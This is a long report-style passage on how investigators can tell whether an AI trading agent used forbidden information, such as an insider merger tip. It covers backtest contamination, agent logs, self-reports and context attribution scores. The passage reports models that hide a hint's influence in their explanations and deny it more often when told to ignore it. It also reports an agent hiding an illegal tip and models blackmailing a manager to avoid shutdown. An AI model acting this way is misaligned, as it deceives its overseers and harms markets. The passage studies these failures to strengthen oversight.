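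The last assumption can also fail, and the test may then miss heavy use. Suppose that γ is 0.5 and that surprises have 100 times the variance of the predictable part, which is plausible for daily returns. Under Gao and colleagues' formula, the return per unit of forecast is 1 when recall is 0, about 5.5 when recall is 0.18, and about 2 when recall is 1. It falls at higher recall because the remembered surprise makes the forecasts larger. If most recall scores were between 0.18 and 1, δ could be negative even though the model was using its memory. Gao and colleagues recommend checking for this by estimating the relation separately at different levels of recall.

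*HindsightBench* (Jia, 2026) gave 15 models monthly US economic data, asked them for market forecasts, and estimated recall from repeated answers rather than token probabilities. In a related regression, the interaction between forecast and recall was significantly positive for Kimi K2.6 and significantly negative for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The outcome in this regression is whether a forecast was correct, not the size of returns, so the results do not directly contradict those for Llama. But they suggest that researchers should not assume the sign means the same thing for a new model or task.

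Some models had memories that did not seem to affect their forecasts. Llama 3.1 70B could often recall market outcomes up to its stated cutoff, but adding the date to the data did not detectably make its forecasts more pessimistic in crisis months. Other models reacted strongly to the date, even when it was false. Jia relabelled real data with dates 66 months away from the true ones, then measured how much more often the models forecast a falling market in crisis months than in calm ones. For Claude Haiku 4.5, this difference was 49.5 percentage points larger when Jia classified months as crisis or calm by their false dates than by their true ones.

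This works like a twin test, since the forecasts followed the swapped date and not the data. It is strong evidence that the model used its knowledge of the period. Some of that knowledge was allowed, though, because a forecaster in October 2008 would also have known that banks were failing.

### From many forecasts to one decision

The coefficient δ describes thousands of forecasts together, so it does not show which of them relied on the model's memory. The model might have used its memory of Kodak and ignored its memory of another company the same week. The coefficient also does not measure γ, so a positive result establishes that the model used its memory, but not how much.

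The result could still matter in an individual case. Under the inference in *Adler*, a high recall score would count as evidence of use, which the researcher could try to rebut. A positive δ for the same model and task would strengthen the inference, much as a trader's habits would. For backtests, Gao and colleagues recommend that researchers use only data from after the cutoff if the test finds contamination. This stricter approach amounts to a possession rule for the whole period before the cutoff.

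### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

A simpler method is to compare a model's accuracy before and after its training cutoff and treat a drop as a sign that it had memorised answers. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this is unreliable. Zhang and Stadie scored five leading models only on questions that were settled after their cutoffs, so no model could have memorised an answer. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions. A model legitimately knows more about events close to its cutoff, and its knowledge then goes out of date.

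Zhang and Stadie also prove that forecasts and outcomes alone are not enough to determine how much memory has improved a score. Researchers also need a comparison, such as a related model that has not seen the outcomes. To test their methods, Zhang and Stadie trained two copies of one model on the same news-style documents, except that only one copy's documents stated how events turned out. With 64 such documents per question, that copy's average squared error was 0.063 lower than the other's. On questions without such documents, the two copies' errors did not differ significantly.

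Even a faint memory of an outcome can improve a forecast's score considerably. Suppose an event happens, and the model would have given it a probability of 0.6 without remembering the outcome. The squared error would be (1 − 0.6)², or 0.16. If memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.8, the error falls by three quarters, to 0.04.

Zhang and Stadie found one clear sign of memory in commercial models. GPT-5.5's advantage over archived forecasts from related models fell by 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff. The archived forecasts are a good comparison because the models made them before anyone knew the outcomes. But only 60 of the questions came from before the cutoff. The other models showed no significant drop, but they could still have smaller effects.

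Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, compared a trading strategy's returns with those that GPT-4o's memory alone would have produced. GPT-4o rated economic data releases without seeing their dates, and the strategy bought the currencies with the best ratings. Izadyar then prompted the model to recall what it could about monthly currency returns and built a "pure hindsight portfolio" from its answers. The strategy's returns were unrelated to this portfolio's. This is useful evidence that the strategy did not rely on those memories, although the model could have used others that the prompts did not bring out.

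### Profit as evidence

Profit may look like the obvious sign that an agent used valuable information. A benchmark from November 2026 shows why it is a poor one. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, ran six models as trading agents on 56 large US stocks in 2020, 2022 and 2026. The agents made a decision after every fifth trading day. For two of the models, Wang also changed the headlines and compared each run with an otherwise matching one:

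| Headlines the agent saw | Average change in total return | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.3 points | −3.4 to +2.7 |
| Another company's | −2.2 points | −5.3 to +1.1 |
| Also those from the evening after the decision | −1.4 points | −4.4 to +1.9 |

The agents earned about as much without headlines as with them, though the intervals are wide enough to allow for a benefit of a few points. They still seem to have used the news, because all five models that traded actively were more likely to buy stocks with better news scores, even after Wang controlled for the price data in the prompt. But the news did not predict the next week's returns, so an investigator who looked only at profits would have concluded that the agents ignored the news.

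The runs with evening headlines come closest to insider trading, because the agents read news before its publication time. The agents still gained nothing measurable, because the software filled their orders at the next morning's opening price, which already reflected the news.

Profit can also have other causes. A simple rule that followed price trends made 67.4% in 2020, more than any agent. An equal investment in all 56 stocks made 40.1% that year, against 17.2% for a fund tracking the S&P 500, because the stocks were those of companies that are large today, so the selection itself relied on knowledge of the future. Luck also affects returns, and two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average.

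Wang also found a case where a model had information but did not appear to use it. When asked how stocks had moved in 2022 and given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna gave answers that had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. But its forecasts for that year were no better when it could see the companies' names than when Wang hid them.

### Circumstantial evidence in agent logs

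Some of the signs regulators look for in trading records are also useful when reviewing an agent's log. The FCA's *Indications of Possible Suspicious Transactions or Orders* lists urgent, unusually large orders from new accounts and trades well out of line with a client's past behaviour. The FCA calls its examples "neither conclusive nor comprehensive". It also notes in its guidance on reporting suspicious trades that a transaction may look innocent until someone sees it in perspective.

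The sequence of events is most useful for clearing an agent, since a tip that arrives after an order cannot have caused it. If an agent always acts within ten seconds of receiving its inputs, a quick order after a tip is equally likely whether or not the agent used the tip, so the likelihood ratio is 1. Timing is stronger evidence of use if the agent normally trades on Fridays but places an extra order on a Tuesday, right after a tip arrives.

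A departure from an agent's usual behaviour can be good evidence that it used forbidden information, but the investigator has to know what is usual under that agent's settings. Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026), followed two fleets of agents for six months. They treated users' settings, prompt templates and the handling of orders as the main variables, because these are what differ between agents in practice. In one of Wang's experiments, a single instruction to hold more cash in uncertain markets cut the share of money in stocks by 30.3 points. Someone who compared the logs without knowing about the instruction might suspect that the agent had acted on a tip. But an operator can find out what is normal by running an agent hundreds of times with the same settings.

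Price movements can also make an agent seem to rely on news when it doesn't. The agents in Wang's benchmark sold 31.4% of their holdings that had recent bad news and 20.3% of the others. When Wang hid the headlines, the agents still sold 31.2% of the holdings with bad news, so they were probably reacting to prices, which had already fallen.

Unexplained accuracy is more promising. Neither fleet in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* could predict the direction of prices, so an agent that repeatedly buys just before good announcements would stand out. If its normal success rate is 50%, it has about a 0.6% chance of being right in at least 16 of 20 independent trades. Copies of one model tend to make the same choices from the same data, so their trades can't be treated as independent. If a thousand copies all buy LING and the price rises, the result should be counted as closer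 to one correct guess than to a thousand.

Logs can also help show that an agent did not have the forbidden information. Wang replayed agents' recorded replies in simulated markets, replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones. If anything the agent saw up to that day changed, future information had leaked into its context. When the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions, the check caught all 48 leaks that Wang had planted. With other days, it missed most of the leaks in the 2026 runs. It cannot detect what a model memorised in training, since the replay never calls the model.

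To check for memorised information, an investigator can look for knowledge that the inputs did not contain. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark based on Chinese stocks in which agents see only prices and figures calculated from them. If an agent mentions a company's brand or industry in its reasoning, the idea must have come from its training. But the idea could be a correct memory or a wrong guess about which company the prices belong to, and the agent might have placed the same order without it.

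## Asking the agent or reading its reasoning

To find out why an agent bought LING, an investigator can also ask it or read the reasoning it wrote before placing the order. Because that reasoning is already in the context when the model places the order, it can help cause the order. If the investigator asks later, the model writes its answer from the record of the run, and the factors that made the purchase likely may have no effect on that answer.

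### The case for self-report

Asking takes one extra reply, whereas a removal test takes dozens or even thousands of runs. Asking also doesn't require the investigator to guess the cause first. A removal test only measures the effect of the item someone chose to remove, and the real cause can be something nobody would think of. In an example from *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemma-3-27B explained a short animation script 30 times, and 26 times it misstated the range of numbers that one function returns. When the function's parameters were called *a* and *b* instead of *max* and *min*, it made the mistake once in 30 tries.

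Another AI model found that cause by trying a series of edits, so the example shows why open-ended explanations would be useful but doesn't show that models can give them. But a supervisor who has never heard of Sally's email is in a similar position. If the agent's reasoning mentions a merger, the supervisor at least knows what to look for.

There is also evidence that explanations contain information about decisions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports tests in which one model predicted another's answers to related questions, with and without the other model's explanation. The explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. Tests of written reasoning led to the same conclusions as tests of explanations meant for users. However, an explanation can improve predictions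 in general and still leave out the one item an investigator cares about.

### The first hint experiments

Researchers usually check self-reports by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours answer B. If the model chooses B with the hint and another answer without it, the hint probably influenced the choice, and a complete account of its reasoning would mention it.

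*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the early results. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues changed models' answers by arranging the example questions in a prompt so that the correct answers followed a pattern, or by attributing an answer to an authority. The models' step-by-step explanations did not mention these features. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

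### An answer key obtained without authorisation

Young repeated the six-hint experiment on 12 models with published weights, using 498 questions. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer. One hint presented its answer as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, so it closely resembles the forbidden information this report is about. Young counted a model as following a hint if it gave the hinted answer with the hint and a different answer without it.

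Young's counts are enough to calculate the share of runs in which models followed each hint. To check whether the reasoning admitted the hint's influence, Young had Claude Sonnet 4 judge whether the reasoning depended on the hint or merely mentioned it. A second method searched the reasoning for telltale words and used a panel of three other models only when the search found none.

| Hint | Runs in which models followed it | Admitted, according to Claude | Admitted, according to the word search and panel |
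|---|---|---|---|
| Answer key obtained without authorisation | about 54% | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| Answer the automated grader expects | about 47% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Opinion of a Stanford professor | about 34% | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Answer key in the question's metadata | about 26% | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Model's own supposed earlier answer | about 11% | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Hinted answer moved to first place | about 3% | – | – |

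By Claude's count, models acknowledged the influence in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size had little effect on the rate.

The two methods' results differ most for the professor. Nearly all the reasoning mentioned the professor, but Claude found that only about half of it relied on the professor's opinion. An agent can likewise mention Sally's tip in its reasoning, reject it, and then decide to buy. Someone who searched the log for the word "merger" would count that mention as an admission.

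Some models may also have been right not to admit using a hint, because the hint may not have changed their answer. Young asked each question only once without a hint, and a model that is unsure may switch to the hinted answer by chance. Reordering the answers produced such a switch in about 3% of runs. If 3% of the runs with the "earlier answer" hint were also chance switches, the true admission rate for that hint would be about half rather than 35.5%. The same correction barely changes the rate for the stolen answer key, because that hint changed many more answers.

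Models were most open about the hints that involved breaking rules, but the same may not be true of Sally's agent. Young's hint was an instruction to use the stolen answer. Sally told the agent in her email not to trade on the merger, so an agent that trades on it anyway has more reason not to mention it.

Young also compared the reasoning with the final answer, which is often all a user sees. Words connected with the hint appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time and in the answers 28.6% of the time. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models recognise the influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer, not to say what they had relied on. A short answer leaves out nearly everything in the reasoning, including innocent steps. Testing whether models would hide the influence requires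 asking them about it.

### Eleven frontier models asked directly

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, did ask. They told each model to end its answer with a line naming any supplied information the answer depended on, or "none". They then compared this line with a removal test. In the main experiment, the information was a user's tentative suggestion of an answer. The test works as follows:

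1. Ask the question once with the suggestion.
2. Ask it four times without the suggestion, and let *c* be the number of answers that match the suggestion anyway.
3. Call the suggestion influential if the first answer matches it and *c* is 0 or 1.
4. Call it non-influential if the first answer doesn't match it, or if *c* is 3 or 4.
5. Leave the case out if the first answer matches it and *c* is 2.

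In the LING case, the tip would count as influential if the agent bought with it and bought in at most one of four runs without it. Four runs are few for a single case. If a model gave a particular answer half the time, with or without the suggestion, the suggestion would still count as influential in about 31% of the cases where the model gave that answer when it was suggested. The labels are good enough to compare models over hundreds of cases, and human annotators questioned only 8 of the 100 they checked.

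A model can make two kinds of error. An omission is a failure to name influential information, and a false attribution names information that made no difference. Zhou and colleagues combine them in a score called balanced accuracy:

BA = ½ [P(named | influential) + P(not named | non-influential)]

A model that always writes "none" scores 0.50, as does one that always names the suggestion or guesses at random. On 1,708 trivia questions and common misconceptions, the eleven frontier models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. The table shows six of them:

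| Model | Influential suggestions named | Non-influential suggestions named | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models named the suggestion in less than a third of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5 mini had the highest rate, but its rate was almost as high when the suggestion had made no difference. The models rarely followed wrong suggestions, so each model's result rests on between 126 and 396 cases where the suggestion changed its answer.

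Zhou and colleagues also tested eight of the models with an answer key in the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. A note said that the key was for grading only. GPT-5 followed the key in 8 cases and GPT-5 mini in 14, and neither ever admitted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro followed it in 40 cases and admitted it in 92% of them, with no false attributions, but it named only 8% of the influential suggestions from users. The sample for GPT-5 is very small, since a model that admitted such use 30% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of never doing so in eight cases. But the contrast for Gemini is large enough to show that a model can usually admit using one kind of information and rarely admit using another, so an operator who wants to rely on a trading agent's word about tips would have to test it on tips.

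### Training on the results of removal tests

Zhou and colleagues then trained four small open models to give better reports, using a method they call CREDIT. A model first answers questions as usual, and the researchers use the removal test to label each piece of supplied information as influential or not. Software then rewrites only the last line of each response to match the label. If the information was influential, the software names it and adds that the model would not have given this answer without it. Otherwise, it writes "none". The researchers then train the model on the corrected responses.

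On a test of 105 trivia questions, balanced accuracy rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. Training on the same lines in shuffled order left the score at 0.50, so the models did not improve just by learning the format. Training a model to acknowledge the influence in its reasoning did not improve its final line, which stayed at 0.50, although its reasoning scored 0.74.

The gap between the trained models and the frontier models is smaller than these figures suggest. On the 1,708 questions that the frontier models answered, the three main trained models scored 0.79 to 0.81. A simple rule can also achieve much of that score. Naming the suggestion whenever the answer matches it scores between 0.76 and 0.89 overall, because models seldom give a wrong answer that someone suggested unless the suggestion influenced them. When the answer matches the suggestion, it is harder to tell whether the model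 needed the suggestion to reach it. On these cases the rule scores 0.50 by construction, while the trained models scored 0.69 to 0.82. This is good evidence that a model can learn to make this distinction, though it still makes many mistakes.

The training also carries over unevenly to types of information it did not cover. It covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, tool results and answers from another AI. It helped somewhat with two other types but barely with notes in the system prompt, such as the answer key. A model trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting tool results, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. In a preliminary test, the model wrote "none" in 63 of 75 cases where a tool result had changed its answer. Such training could therefore make false denials more common for any type of forbidden information that the developer left out of it. Zhou and colleagues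 acknowledge that someone could also use the labels to train a model to conceal influence.

Karvonen and colleagues trained two models on a related question, whether a particular change to the prompt would have changed the model's behaviour. They asked this after each response, and they knew the correct answer because they had already tested the change. The models also became much better at saying whether their answers would have changed without a planted hint, though the training included no such hints.

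The researchers then tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider lacks. They trained both Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on examples of Qwen's behaviour. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the result was the same when they reversed the roles. The trained models also did no better than Claude Opus 4.8 given the same transcripts. If this holds more widely, an agent's explanation of why it bought LING deserves about as much weight as an explanation from another capable model given its log and examples of its past behaviour.

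### Reasoning that leaves out the hint

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue that an omission is not a sign that written reasoning is false, because the reasoning is a short summary of a very large computation and any summary leaves things out. Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) also distinguish omission from falsehood in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. They call an explanation incomplete if it omits something that influenced the answer and unsound if it cites something that did not.

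Zaman and Srivastava first sampled more explanations, since a model that omits the hint only for brevity should mention it in some of them. With a professor's hint, Gemma-3-4b mentioned the hint in at least one of 16 explanations about 90% of the time, while two other small models stayed below 50%. The 90% figure is weaker evidence for brevity than it looks, because a 13% chance of mentioning the hint in each explanation would be enough to produce it. Extra samples made little difference for hints in metadata or visual markings, so brevity alone does not seem to explain those omissions.

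Their better argument comes from separating two routes by which a hint can reach the answer. It can affect the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Let *p*(*x*, *r*) be the probability of the hinted answer for a prompt *x* followed by reasoning *r*. If *x*ₕ is the prompt with the hint and *r*ₕ is the reasoning the model wrote after seeing it, then

direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *r*) − *p*(*x*, *r*)

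indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *r*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *r*)

The indirect effect is the effect of giving the model reasoning produced with the hint, but not the hint itself. With the professor's hint, it was reliably above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, even though the researchers had selected reasoning that did not appear to mention the hint. Some of that reasoning probably did name the professor, because the model that checked for mentions found only 31% of the ones that human readers found.

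Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, avoided this problem by hand-picking the examples. They took 40 questions on which a professor's hint made a small DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the hinted wrong answer. For each question they picked one piece of reasoning that ended in the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave the model the question without the hint, added the first sentence of that reasoning, and let it continue 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on.

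The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as sentences were added, and no single step accounted for the change. The hint seems to have affected many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, such models often begin to correct themselves with the word "Wait", and the model used it 30% less often when it had seen the hint.

In the LING scenario, this would mean a tip could lead the agent to give slightly more weight to a fall in the share price and slightly less to the recommendation to hold. Every sentence in its reasoning could be a fair point about the public evidence, so a reader would find nothing false, even though the agent might have held the shares without the tip.

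A model's explanation can also leave out a protected attribute that affected its decision. Luo and colleagues reproduce an earlier example in which GPT-3.5 chose between two candidates for a nursing job. It preferred the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped only the candidates' genders, it preferred the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills or experience, and none in 100 trials of each version attributed the choice to gender.

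Reading many explanations together can reveal such a pattern. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B write 500 assessments of each version of a résumé. The versions differed only in the candidate's name, which was chosen to suggest a particular gender and ethnicity. They then grouped similar sentences from the assessments, such as remarks that the candidate was overqualified. Differences in how often each kind of sentence appeared accounted for about 77.5% of the difference in interview decisions between a Black woman and a White man, though the pattern was statistically significant for only five of the eight résumés.

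Zaman and Srivastava are therefore right that written reasoning can be a genuine part of how a model reached its answer even when it leaves out something that influenced the model. But such reasoning can't clear an agent, because an account that omits Sally's tip doesn't show that the agent ignored the tip, even if everything in the account is true. Monitoring systems typically review both an AI agent's actions and its written reasoning, and several of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

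### What admissions and denials are worth

Richard Smith said in a voicemail that he had sold his shares because he knew the price would fall. The voicemail would have been excellent evidence if the judge had allowed it. An agent's admission is less reliable, because a model's explanation can have little to do with why it acted.

Macar and colleagues found signs of this in a scenario where a model receives information that its company will shut it down and that the responsible manager is having an affair. They took reasoning from four models in cases that had ended in blackmail. Some of it contained statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". When they resampled the reasoning until such statements no longer appeared, the models' decisions hardly changed. Sentences that laid out a plan had more effect. The threat of a shutdown remained in the prompt,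 so it may still have been a cause. But the experiment shows that a striking confession in an agent's reasoning may have had almost no effect on what the agent did next.

The figures from Zhou and colleagues make it possible to estimate what a report is worth. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 50% chance that a piece of information was influential, and then reads the model's last line. The line changes that probability as follows:

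| Model and type of information | After an admission | After a denial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, user's suggestion | 52% | 45% |
| GPT-5.5, user's suggestion | 71% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, user's suggestion | 83% | 48% |
| Qwen3-8B after training, user's suggestion | 87% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, answer key in system prompt | close to 100% | 7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 almost always denies using forbidden information, so its denials are almost useless as evidence. Its admissions are fairly good evidence because they are rare. GPT-5 mini's denials and admissions are both weak evidence.

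How much an admission proves also depends on how often the agent is influenced. The suggestion influenced GPT-5.5 to follow it in roughly 8% of cases. An admission raises the probability of influence from 8% to only about 17%, so most of the model's admissions would be false. An investigator who already has other evidence against an agent, such as a departure from its usual trading, can give an admission more weight.

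Denials are probably even less reliable when the information is forbidden. Luo and colleagues told two models to ignore any opinion the user had expressed. In cases where the user's opinion had changed the answer, Qwen3.5-9B mentioned that opinion 22.5% of the time without this instruction and 1.9% of the time with it, after a correction for chance. For Gemma-4-12B, the rate fell from 12.0% to zero. In the Apollo simulation, too, the agent concealed the tip in a larger share of its purchases when the prompt discouraged illegal trades. A prohibition may prevent some uses of the information, but it seems to make the remaining ones harder to discover by asking.

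The wording of the question also matters. *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026) tested models that work with both images and text by asking what answer each would give without one of its inputs, then withholding that input. The researchers tried four other wordings with two of the models. The answers changed more often than the models had predicted in 52 of 64 comparisons and less often in four. Removing a remark that an unchanged answer was normal raised one median prediction of change from 10.3% to 32.0%. An agent that says it would have bought LING anyway may therefore be repeating an assumption in the question.

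An admission is useful even when it doesn't prove reliance. If it contains details the agent could only have got from the tip, it proves that the agent had the tip and identifies the item to remove in a further test. A denial provides no such lead, but an operator can make the agent decide without the information it denied using. Luo and colleagues remove from the prompt everything the model's explanation did not credit, then ask the model again in a new context. If a trading agent says it didn't rely on Sally's email, the operator can delete the email and everything derived from it, let the agent decide again, and carry out only the second decision.

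## Attribution scores and readings of a model's internals

Attribution methods score how much each part of the context contributed to an output, and they don't depend on the agent's own report. Like asking the agent, they don't require knowing in advance which information to suspect. A supervisor who has never heard of Sally's email could score everything the trading agent read before it bought LING, then look closely at the highest-scoring items.

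*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes attribution, which looks for the text that caused a statement, from citation, which looks for text that supports it. If an agent misreads a report of falling sales as good news and buys the stock, the report caused the purchase without supporting it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly notes that a false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. A ban on using information concerns what caused a decision, so a tool that finds good citations may be the wrong one for enforcing it.

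### Leave-one-out scores

The simplest method removes each item in turn. For an output *Y* and a context *C*, the leave-one-out score of item *i* is

*s*ᵢ = log *p*(*Y* | *C*) − log *p*(*Y* | *C* without *i*)

This is essentially the likelihood test that Lorup used on private notes, applied to every item instead of only the suspected one. For a context of 98 sentences, the model must process the text 99 times, once in full and once without each sentence. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) lists ways researchers have found to shorten this work: reusing stored computations, scoring large blocks before small ones, or calculating the scores with a smaller model.

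### A tip in two documents

Suppose the merger tip appears both in Sally's email and in a shared meeting note. The chance that the agent buys LING is 0.1 with neither document and 0.9 with either or both. Removing either document alone leaves the chance at 0.9, so each gets a leave-one-out score of zero. An investigator who relied on these scores would conclude that neither document influenced the agent, even though removing both would lower the chance to 0.1.

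Shapley values, which come from game theory, avoid this mistake by measuring what an item adds to every possible combination of the others. For *n* items, the value of item *i* is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of items that excludes *i*, |*S*| is the number of items in *S*, and *v*(*S*) is the chance of a purchase when the context contains only those items and the fixed instructions. The fraction is the probability that exactly the items in *S* come before *i* in a random ordering of all the items. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the chance of a purchase from adding item *i* to the context.

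Two documents can arrive in only two orders. If the email comes first, it raises the chance by 0.8, from 0.1 to 0.9, and if it comes after the note, it adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore 0.4. The note's is also 0.4, and the two averages add up to the full difference of 0.8.

Shapley values have a blind spot of their own. Suppose the email reports that "Project Falcon" is about to be taken over, and the note explains that Falcon is LING. Neither document is any use alone, so the chance of a purchase is 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise. The Shapley values are the same as before:

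| How the documents combine | Leave-one-out score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0.4 |
| The agent needs both | 0.8 | 0.4 |

These cases are very different for someone trying to keep the tip out of the decision, because deleting one document has no effect in the first case but is enough in the second. Leave-one-out scores distinguish the cases, although in the second they add up to 1.6, twice the real difference. It makes sense to calculate both scores when there are few documents.

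Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for many documents, because even 20 items have more than a million combinations. *TracLLM* (2025) describes the usual shortcut of adding the items in a limited number of random orders and averaging the change each item produces. The estimates are poor if there are too few orders, but using many takes a lot of computation for long contexts. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses such scores to decide which passages a model should keep, treats leave-one-out as a less accurate but reasonable choice when computation is limited.

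Duplicates can also make a tip look like something the model already knew. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) sets negative leave-one-out scores to zero and calculates each passage's share of the total. If a passage's share is below average, the method treats the model's own knowledge as the main source. Both copies of the merger tip have a share of zero, so this rule would attribute the purchase mainly to the model's own knowledge.

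### ContextCite's random removals

ContextCite removes many items at once and works out afterwards which ones mattered:

1. Divide the context into sources, usually sentences.
2. Remove a random selection of them and calculate the probability *p* of the original output. Do this with, say, 32 different selections.
3. Convert each probability to log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which can take any value, positive or negative.
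4. Fit a linear model, *b* + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ, to the results. Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* was present and 0 if it was not.

The weights *w*ᵢ are the scores. The fitting procedure pushes small weights to zero, which works because an output usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 selections were enough to find the two of 98 sentences that accounted for most of an answer about the weather in Antarctica. Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the method on two small models, using up to 1,000 examples from each of three sets of questions and news articles. With 32 selections, it matched or beat leave-one-out.

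ContextCite would give both copies of the tip a positive score. But it assumes that their effects add up, which they don't when either copy is enough. Its linear model, fitted to all four combinations without the push towards zero, predicts a purchase 25% of the time with neither copy, 75% with one and 96% with both. The true figures are 10%, 90% and 90%.

Leave-one-out, Shapley values and ContextCite all measure how the output changes when text is removed, so they share the weaknesses of removal tests. For example, if the agent's earlier reasoning repeats the tip, that second copy can push the score of Sally's email towards zero.

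### How common copies are

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often documents repeat the facts that a question depends on. In a test sample of questions about long documents, 19.5% depended on a fact that also appeared outside the place the benchmark had marked as its source. The rate was higher for financial reports, at 14 of 26 questions, because companies restate the same figures in summaries and tables.

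They then took questions that four models had answered correctly from pages containing a copy, and masked the evidence. The samples were small, with 25 to 32 questions per model:

| Model | Still correct with the marked source masked | Still correct with every known copy masked |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, text only | 76.0% | 20.0% |

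Testing only the marked source missed a real dependence on the fact in 41% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. Some answers did not change even under the full masking because the value was still visible in a figure or logo.

When Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite on the same pages, a passage with a copy elsewhere received about a third of the score of a passage without one, and its average rank fell from 2.7 to 13.0. ContextCite divided the score among the copies, which together scored about as much as a single passage normally would. A supervisor who inspects only the top few items could miss a tip that several documents repeat. Adding up the scores of all the documents that mention the merger would help, but the supervisor would first have to know that the merger matters, which removes some of the advantage of attribution.

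No set of maskings can show which copy the model read. That hardly matters if every copy is forbidden, but it would matter if the news had also appeared in a newspaper the agent was allowed to use.

### Attention and gradient scores

Two cheaper kinds of score need no removals. Language models use a mechanism called attention, in which many small units, or heads, decide how much to draw from each earlier token. If α_h(*t*, *s*) is the weight that head *h* gives to token *s* when the model is working at position *t*, an attention score for item *i* is

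*a*ᵢ = average over heads of Σ_{s in i} α_h(*t*, *s*)

A gradient score measures how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the numbers that represent each token, its embedding *e*ₛ:

*g*ᵢ = Σ_{s in i} ‖ ∂ log *p*(*Y* | *C*) / ∂*e*ₛ ‖₁

The double bars mean that the method adds up the sizes of the changes and ignores their signs.

At best, both scores correlate with influence. A head can draw heavily on a token and later parts of the model can discard the result. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, which may be a poor guide to the effect of deleting the whole item. If Sally's email has already made the purchase almost certain, a tiny change to the email barely alters the probability, so its gradient is small. Neither score shows direction, so an email that stopped the agent from trading could score as high as one that made it trade. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that attention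 scores came close to ContextCite's results for one of their two models and did quite poorly for the other.

Recent work has made attention scores much better at finding relevant text, though relevant text doesn't necessarily influence a model's decision. In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) studied models that choose among fixed options without writing anything first. They trained a simple formula to predict leave-one-out scores from attention weights, then tested whether it found the passages that people had marked as evidence for 3,279 questions. On models built from Google's Gemma, the formula found these passages more reliably than leave-one-out did. It added 2% to 7% to the running time, while leave-one-out took 33 to 36 times as long.

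Jevidence also found the right evidence when the model had answered incorrectly, and it beat leave-one-out on questions that the model answered without relying on the context. This suited Cheng and colleagues, who were looking for evidence relevant to the question, but an investigator needs to know what influenced the model. Sally's email is highly relevant to whether LING is a good purchase, so a tool of this kind would probably highlight it even if the agent had ignored it.

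### CausalArmor and agents' tool calls

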